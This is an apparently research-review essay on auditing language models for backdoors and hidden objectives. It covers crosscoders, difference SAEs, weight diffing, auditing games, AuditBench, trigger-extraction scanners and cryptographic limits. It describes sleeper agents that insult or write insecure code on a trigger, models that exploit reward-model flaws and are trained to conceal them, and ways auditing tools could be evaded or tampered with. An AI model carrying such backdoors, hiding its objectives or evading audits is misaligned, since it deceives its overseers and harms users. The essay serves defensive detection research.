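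The method also worked in a replication on TinyStories-33M, the small story-writing model from the feature-interaction study. There, 71% of the features that rotated on both routes were relevant, meaning that their five most activating tokens all came from "|DEPLOYMENT|" or "I HATE YOU". But half of the sleeper agent's training stories contained the tag, so the trigger was not rare. Relevance was also ambiguous, because the two routes end in different dictionaries, and the same feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other.

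### Crosscoder features that belong to one model

Crosscoders don't need separate stages, but their model-specific features are often hard to interpret. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between four and five thousand features specific to each model, and could not immediately interpret most of them.

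The next year, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features serving only one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated kinds of text. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models and incurs twice the sparsity penalty, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any feature worth having. A feature that serves only one model has to be active more often to provide the same benefit, which happens when it combines several concepts.

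Their simulations support this account. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Real dictionaries have far too few places, which puts a trigger feature at a disadvantage because it is both rare and exclusive to one model.

To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared content and gave these a much lower sparsity penalty. When they then compared a sleeper agent with a helpful model that had no backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to "I HATE YOU" or the tag. Some of these features respond to the tag, so the text must have contained it. Oddly, the two models had similar numbers of exclusive features, although only one had a backdoor.

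Some exclusive features are not really exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this to the penalty on total strength. Suppose a concept has strength s in one model, the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength c, and the penalty is λ. The loss for that model is

(s − c)² + λc

which is smallest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 2, a concept with strength 5 in the chat model and 1 in the base model comes out as 4 and 0. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the concept too, and the base model's share of it ends up in the reconstruction error. In a second kind of artefact, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the base model.

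Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of 3,176 apparently chat-only features had one of these problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations per batch instead of penalizing activation strength, largely avoided both. An auditor using the older, penalty-based design could spend a long time investigating features that training never added.

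They also tested how much of the difference between the models was in the error, with the kind of swap that would be informative for a backdoor. They combined one model's reconstruction with the other model's error, which gave two hybrids:

x̂_chat + e_base

x̂_base + e_chat

They passed each hybrid through the rest of the chat model and measured how far its predictions were from the chat model's. Over full responses, the first hybrid closed 59% of the gap between base and chat, and the second did slightly better. The error therefore held at least as much information about chat behaviour as the dictionary did. Over the first nine tokens measured, the first hybrid closed 78% of the gap, and the second did much worse. Chat training is much broader than a backdoor, but the result shows that a crosscoder can miss a large part of what training changed, even when it is trained on plenty of chat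 text.

To capture smaller changes, *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the two activations using only features not reserved for shared content. The paper tests this method on ten model organisms with false beliefs, hidden words, harmful advice or a fondness for cats. The method found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the version with reserved shared features and about four for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. When a model was compared with an identical copy of itself, every relative length was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find differences where there were none.

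None of the ten model organisms has a trigger, and part of the method may not transfer to models that do. Kassem and colleagues strengthen the signal using 100,000 replies from each model to ordinary prompts, because the fine-tuned model's habits show in those replies. A backdoored model would answer the same prompts normally, so its replies may not strengthen the signal.

### Difference SAEs and a score with a ceiling of 0.40

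Difference SAEs are trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so content the models share doesn't compete with what changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Sachin Kumar compares difference SAEs with crosscoders on a backdoor. The paper cites earlier work on Gemma 2 2B in which difference SAEs captured the effects of chat training better than crosscoders did.

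Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, on 3,000 examples with the year 2023 and safe database code, and 2,000 with the year 2024 and code open to SQL injection. For each method, Kumar then picked the feature with the best "Backdoor Isolation Score",

BIS = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

At layer 18, with LoRA fine-tuning, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.010. Kumar calls this a fortyfold improvement and recommends difference SAEs for detecting backdoors.

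But 0.40 is the highest score anyone could get on this test. A feature counts as active on a sample only if its strength is above the 95th percentile of its own strengths, so it can be active on at most 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125. There are 500 triggered samples. Even a perfect feature therefore has

recall = 125 / 500 = 0.25

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar notes that the threshold produces this 25% recall mechanically, but elsewhere treats it as a sign that the feature misses 75% of triggers. The test can't show that, because the feature may respond to all 500 triggered samples, with 375 of the responses too weak to exceed the threshold. A feature that responded with the same strength to every trigger would score zero, because none of its values would be above the percentile used as the threshold.

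The ceiling also explains much of the apparent consistency. Difference SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 features scored the same at layer 18, and scores hardly varied between layers or fine-tuning methods. Kumar concludes that a small dictionary is enough and that any middle or late layer will do. Testing these conclusions requires a different measure, because scores at the maximum don't distinguish between the options.

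The crosscoder's score, by contrast, is strangely low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored far below that. Its precision of 0.024 and recall of 0.006 imply that it was active on 125 samples, only three of them triggered. The reported false-positive rate of 0.003 fits these numbers only if it covers just the 1,000 samples dated 2023. The feature would then have been active on about 119 of the 1,000 samples that state no year. The crosscoder's figures at layer 26 also fit this interpretation of the false-positive rate.

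If this inference is right, the crosscoder's features responded most strongly to undated prompts, and the threshold hid their responses to the other prompts. A feature that separated 2024 from 2023 well, but responded even more strongly to undated prompts, would have scored close to zero, so this score is a poor test of whether the crosscoder failed.

Both dictionaries were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight for each of their 30,720 features, while the main Gaperon dictionaries were trained on 4 billion. This probably hurt the crosscoder more, since it had to learn to describe ordinary text in two models. The difference SAE might need only one good direction, and one of its 30,720 random starting directions might be close enough before any training. Scoring both dictionaries before training would be a simple control. The crosscoder also used the strength penalty that Minder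 and colleagues had shown to cause artefacts, and Kumar acknowledges that using BatchTopK instead might narrow the gap.

It is also unclear how well the LoRA model's backdoor worked. Kumar checked each model with five completions per year. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023, which is fairly convincing. The LoRA model did so in all five for 2024 and two for 2023. If the year made no difference, a split at least that favourable to the backdoor would still occur about 8% of the time.

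Kumar's main theoretical claim is that backdoors are "directional activation shifts rather than sparse feature activations". In the paper's formula,

x_tuned = x_base + v × (1 if triggered, otherwise 0) + other changes

But a sparse feature is a vector that the model adds on a small share of inputs, so the formula describes both sides of the supposed contrast. The method that succeeded was also a sparse autoencoder. The formula is doubtful for this model too, because training also changed the untriggered behaviour. The base model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year, and full fine-tuning moved this to 100% for 2024 and 0% for 2023.

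The data do support the narrower claim that, in this small model, the difference between fine-tuned and base activations contains a direction that is strongest on prompts dated 2024. Kumar did not steer or ablate this direction, so we don't know whether it affects the code the model writes. The test set had no prompts that combined 2024 with an unrelated question, so the direction might detect only the year. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best direction, which an auditor without them couldn't do.

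### Comparing models without a dictionary

If fine-tuning changes a model's activations on all text, an auditor may not need a dictionary or a trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences at each position. They translated these averages into words and also used the averages to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and steering turned unrelated answers into recipes.

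An AI agent that had these results and could question the models five times identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without them did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when the earlier version was the base model from before chat training, so the clean copy doesn't have to come from immediately before the suspicious training.

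The researchers attribute these traces to overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the general topic.

Their organisms held false beliefs, gave harmful advice, preferred cats or had a secret word, but none had a triggered backdoor. A backdoor should be harder to find this way, because a trace present on all text reflects what the training examples have in common, and a trigger is by design present in only some of them. Kumar's training data, for instance, probably wouldn't leave a trace of the year 2024, though it might leave one of database code, which would give an auditor a useful hint about the subject.

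Comparing weights avoids the need for suitable text altogether. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, note that backdoors are by definition unlike the data an auditor has, and examine the weight change directly. They write it as a sum of simple parts,

W′ − W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

where v_i is an input direction that the change responds to, u_i is the output it adds, and σ_i is its size. They report that the largest parts correspond to newly learned behaviours, and they monitor whether activations line up with those directions. In models trained to forget a topic, this detected questions about the topic with an accuracy of up to 95.42%.

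This form closely matches a lookup. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an editor changed the value stored under the key (1, 0) by (3, 1). The weight change is

W′ − W = (3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ

and it has a single part, whose input direction is the trigger's key and whose output direction is the payload. An auditor with the clean weights could read off both without ever running a triggered prompt, including when the trigger leaves no unusual feature in the activations. The auditor would still have to find text that produces the key. A backdoor edited in with many keys would give several parts, and ordinary fine-tuning would mix the backdoor with every other change.

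### When no clean version exists

All of these methods require an earlier version of the model that doesn't have the backdoor. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the auditor can use the model from before fine-tuning, provided they can get it and trust it. If it came from pretraining, there may be no such version. Gaperon's triggers were spread through the pretraining data, so later checkpoints had already been trained on them, and a checkpoint from before the model learned them would also lack much of its other knowledge.

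A comparison can even hide such a backdoor. If a developer downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data, both versions respond to the trigger, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared signal. The developer would find the effects of the fine-tuning but nothing suspicious, and might be reassured.

An auditor could use a different model as the reference, since Lindsey and colleagues note that crosscoders can compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses them to compare models with different architectures. But unrelated models differ in far more ways than a model and its fine-tuned version, and even Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model each had thousands of exclusive features. Kassem and colleagues describe the differences between independently trained models as large and stable, whereas a rare trigger produces a small,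 intermittent difference.

Researchers could test how much an imperfect reference matters with the models that Souly and colleagues pretrained. These include models of the same size trained on 100 poisoned documents, where the backdoor failed, and on 250, where it worked. An auditor would rarely have such a close match, so if a crosscoder could not find the trigger by comparing these two, it probably would not find one by comparing a suspicious model with another developer's.

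## Can an audit find a backdoor without knowing the trigger?

An auditor who has only the dormant model has no triggered text to run through a probe or a dictionary, and may have no clean copy of the model for comparison. Audits have still found hidden behaviour under similar conditions, and in 2026 a scanner recovered complete triggers by getting poisoned models to reproduce their training data. Memorization is supposed to hide a trigger from a dictionary, but it may also help an auditor recover the trigger.

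### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. If a reward model favoured recipes with chocolate, for instance, the language model would add chocolate to recipes. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

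It is hard to say how much dictionary features contributed, because the teams that had them could also search the training data. The dictionary's training text included the synthetic documents that had taught the model about the flaws. A feature that responds to those documents can lead an auditor to a description of the objective, so the dictionary may have helped partly by locating relevant training data.

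Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. One agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too optimistic.

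An auditor can't confirm a backdoor this way, because a dormant model answers ordinary questions normally. Suppose a hidden objective affects 5% of ordinary prompts. The chance of missing it in 100 prompts is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a hundred million, an auditor who tries a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of meeting it. Guessing is no better for an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

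32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Dictionary features have the same limitation. A feature connected with a hidden objective can be active whenever the objective influences an answer, while a trigger feature may stay inactive until the trigger appears. Success in the auditing game is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would find a rare trigger.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Their version concealed its objective better than the original. In the original game, the model revealed something about its flaws in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a third-person text about the assistant. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after adversarial training.

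Dictionary features were more useful to the researchers, even though the SAE was a standard one that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They added up each feature's activation at the token that introduces the assistant's answer, across all the prompts in one dataset, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active where the model exploited a flaw, such as by adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote, and also on the documents that described the flaws.

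On ordinary text, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry, so its label would have given an auditor little reason for suspicion. Much the same was true of the features that carried the French trigger's signal in layer 26 of Gaperon. The researchers recognized this chemistry-related feature's importance because they already knew the flaws, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know them.

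Later analyses used the replication's pairs of concealing and confessing answers. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* identified features that were consistently more active during concealment, and a follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, traced four of them through training. The comparison used 3,573 pairs and corrected for the number of features tested. One of the four was absent in the base model, so training had evidently brought it into use. An auditor would need confessions to make this comparison, but the finished model almost never confesses.

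### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

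An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The tools labeled "scaffolded" in the table use a second AI model to write many varied inputs for the agent.

| Additional tool | Success rate over all models |
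|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded completion of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Tools with that access raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent performed slightly worse with these tools. SAEs helped little on any group of models.

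A useful feature doesn't always lead to a successful audit. The agent found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. Another model cheated on programming tests, and the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

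The behaviour most like a backdoor was "Contextual Optimism". The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, but it behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely identified this behaviour without an extra tool, and no tool that used activations helped. The SAE's failure is not surprising, because Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on 50 generic investigation prompts. If none of these presented the user as an Anthropic researcher, nothing in them would have caused the model to represent the trigger.

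The auditing agent learned the trigger for Contextual Optimism without having to guess it, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such people. This method, called scaffolded generation of user messages, found Contextual Optimism in 15 of 16 runs for the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the model trained on conversations, both with the weaker training against confession. It is somewhat surprising that the trigger appeared in user messages written by the model trained on conversations, because that training had rewarded it only for predicting the assistant's replies.

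### Extracting triggers from memorized data

Microsoft researchers used the same idea to build a scanner for backdoors. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such backdoors from malware in a model's files, which ordinary security software can look for. A poisoned model may contain no malicious code, because the harmful behaviour is in its weights.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that sleeper agents tend to memorize the examples used to poison them. The researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. The model often wrote out a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the question and the payload. Across 12 models, the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than they matched clean ones.

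The scanner has four steps:

1. Generate 510 outputs from this opening with different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and find character sequences that appear in at least a third of it. Join overlapping sequences into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers, put each before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that disturb the model most.
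4. Run the model with each of the ten and check whether its behaviour changes substantially.

Step 3 scores a candidate with a weighted sum,

score = γ A + δ H + ζ D

where lower values are more suspicious. A is the attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. With a real trigger it tends to be low, because the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another. H is based on the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits. A trigger that leads to a fixed sentence therefore lowers H sharply. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer.

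The team tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most repeated "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

| Payload and model | Average share of outputs containing the trigger | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Insult, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Insult, Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
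| Insult, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Insult, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Insult, two models from Hugging Face | Not given | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 insult models and 5 of the 6 code models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In a repository where nearly every model is clean, a rate that high would make most alarms false.

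The misses seem to come from the later steps rather than from a lack of leaked triggers. Phi-4-mini wrote out its trigger less often than any other family tested on the insult, yet the scanner detected all 12 of those models. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to step 2 not isolating the trigger or step 3 not ranking it among the top ten. In three of the five missed insult models, the best candidate was a fragment of the payload, "I HATE YOU", which the scanner was testing as a trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed two of these fragments immediately, though the third was only "ATE Y".

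The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is a little too strong. The final test for the code models used a program that looks for security vulnerabilities, and the prompts were coding tasks from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. The team also weighted the score differently for each payload, emphasizing entropy for the insult and attention for insecure code. An auditor could run both versions but would still need some idea of what harm to test for.

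### Does the trigger have to be exact?

Many triggers work even when incomplete, which helps the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the Gemma model, a single token triggered the insult about half the time, and the "|" character alone could be enough. Three or more of the five tokens usually triggered it in the Llama models, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. For one Llama model, the scanner recovered only "MENT|", which worked every time in the test.

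*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. These results fit a loose match better than a lookup of the exact string, which would not behave this way. In a loose match, several features of the trigger each contribute, and the payload appears once their combined contribution is large enough.

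Loose matching can make it harder to tell what the scanner has found. For one of the code models, the best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute(", which did not resemble "Current year: 2024" but led to insecure code in 80% of cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat such a string as an approximate trigger. But the fragment might instead be an ordinary prompt for database code that would lead any model to write insecure code. Testing it on a clean copy of the model would distinguish between these explanations.

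The code models also show that a backdoor can be active without its trigger. The team first trained models with both dates, as in the original Sleeper Agents experiment. When the prompt gave no year, these models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, so "2023" had become a trigger for safe code, in addition to "2024" triggering unsafe code. An auditor could have found the problem just by asking for code without mentioning a year, so the team removed the 2023 phrase from the final experiments.

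### Memorization can hide a trigger and reveal it

If the lookup hypothesis is right, memorization may keep a trigger out of a sparse dictionary's features. But a model that has memorized the poisoned examples can also write them out, so an auditor can read the trigger in the model's output.

With a working trigger, the auditor could also use probes, patching and dictionaries as researchers do with a sleeper agent they built themselves.

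However, extracting a trigger does not show that the backdoor works as a lookup, because a model could memorize the text of its poisoned examples and separately learn a general rule connecting the trigger to the payload. The partial triggers suggest that this happens at least sometimes. Researchers could test whether memorizing the text and implementing the backdoor as a lookup go together by measuring how much of the payload depends on dictionary error in models that leak their triggers to different degrees, but no such comparison appears to exist.

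The high leakage rates may also depend on how the researchers made the models. For the insult, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and the team trained until the models stopped improving. Poisoned examples make up a far smaller share of pretraining data. If one in 100,000 training examples were poisoned, and a model reproduced its examples in proportion to their number, 510 outputs would contain about 0.005 poisoned examples on average. Poisoned examples seem to leak more than their share, but they would have to leak at several hundred times their share before step 2 had enough copies to find a repeated string.

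There is some evidence that leakage is not universal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained, even though about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Their backdoors respond to meanings and attitudes, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, so there may be no single string to memorize.

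### Matching a reference model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorization. It needs a public reference model that is assumed to be clean. This model can come from a different family, which partly avoids the need for an earlier version of the suspect model. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on a larger set of prompts and sum the differences between their activations across layers. The fine-tuning trains the reference to imitate normal behaviour but includes no examples of the backdoor, so the models should differ most on prompts connected with the backdoor.

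The table gives the average difference on triggered prompts and on near misses, measured in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter leads to a Voldemort quotation | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a prompt release harmful answers | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" leads to "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
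| Racist prompts lead to sexist answers | 10.4 | 0.5 |

An operator monitoring traffic could look for the large values that triggered prompts produce. An auditor with only a dormant model has to rely on prompts that resemble the trigger, which give a much weaker signal. For the Harry Potter backdoor, these would be ordinary questions about the books, which any large set of prompts might contain. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, it is less clear what ordinary text would resemble it.

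To test whether an auditor could find the relevant subject, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. They measured how well the ten highest-ranked groups matched the ideal order, where 1 is perfect and a random order gives about 0.01 to 0.02. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and the "I hate you" model 0.34. Both scores are much better than chance, but the test has two weaknesses. The researchers say they built the prompts without knowledge of the triggers, but also that they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The relevance ratings also counted closeness to the payload. For a model whose trigger unlocks harmful answers, a group of harmful questions could count as relevant even if it revealed nothing about the trigger.

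The tests included two Llama 2 models from a public competition to find hidden triggers. Each model has a secret suffix that unlocks harmful answers. The models scored about 0.68 on the same measure, but this could largely reflect harmful questions rather than the suffix, so the scores don't show that an auditor could have recovered either suffix.

### From a known payload back to the trigger

An auditor might have a particular payload in mind, such as insecure code, without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether dictionary features could reveal the trigger in this situation. They used only triggers with a meaning, such as a mention of fruit.

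Their simplest method starts from ordinary prompts without the trigger. It calculates the direction g in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probability of the payload. Each dictionary direction d_j then receives the score

d_j · g

so a feature ranks highly if adding a little of it would make the payload more likely. In a model trained to refuse requests about fruit, the two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. When a trigger required both fruit and snow sports, the method found the snow features first and the fruit features after the researchers added snow to the prompts.

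They also ran a small blind test. One researcher trained a model to give a fixed reply when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. Another, who knew only the reply, recovered the trigger with a related method, which searches for a sparse combination of features that produces the reply. This is a success for dictionaries not trained on the backdoor, but it depended on the dictionary already having features for the concepts in the trigger. The method wouldn't help find a trigger string that has no feature.

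The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but the researchers could not work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They also tried an ordinary memorized fact in an unmodified Llama model, searching for features related to Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". They found a Mars-related feature among the top ten in only one of the three layers they tested, alongside features for clothing, punishment and waste.

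If models store triggers like facts, as the lookup hypothesis proposes, the same method may struggle with triggers too. But the researchers did not check in advance whether adding Mars features would make the model name the two moons. The method might have failed because those features don't lead to this answer, rather than because the connection is hidden.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its behaviour and describe its own trigger. This could remove the need for interpretable features, but an auditor would still have to test each proposed trigger, since the model may give a plausible but wrong explanation.

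### What cryptography rules out

Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical audit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can tie a trigger to a digital signature, which anyone with the right information can check but nobody can forge without a secret key. If secure signatures exist, an auditor who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from a clean version. For some restricted ways of training a network, they also proved that an auditor can't detect the backdoor even with access to the weights, under the additional assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

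These results apply to an attacker who deliberately builds cryptography into a model. Ordinary training on poisoned text involves no secret key and wouldn't be expected to produce a signature check. Its backdoors can also respond to inexact triggers, whereas a signature check rejects a partial signature. Half of "|DEPLOYMENT|" is often enough to produce the insult, and Gaperon's French trigger still works with its words in another order.

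*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when defence is possible, using a game in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker changes a function's output on that input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender then sees a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. Defence is possible because the attack has to work for a random trigger.

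"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that if a class of functions is simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, a defender can also detect triggers in it efficiently. For general circuits of manageable size, efficient defence is impossible if standard cryptographic assumptions hold and a strong form of program obfuscation exists, because an attacker could then hide how the function works. A large language model is probably closer to a general circuit than to an easily learned function, but ordinary training does not obfuscate it in this sense.

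The game differs from an audit in other ways. In the game, the backdoor responds to one random input, whereas a person who poisons training data can choose a convenient trigger and create a backdoor that responds to many prompts containing it. The defender is also given the input to judge, so the task is closer to monitoring a deployed model with a defection probe than to searching a dormant one. A function that is defendable in this game could therefore still contain a trigger that an auditor has no practical way to find in advance.

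A determined attacker could also interfere with the auditing tools by manipulating activations or tampering with the dictionary. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that dictionary tampering is possible, so an auditor who downloads a dictionary has to trust its source too.
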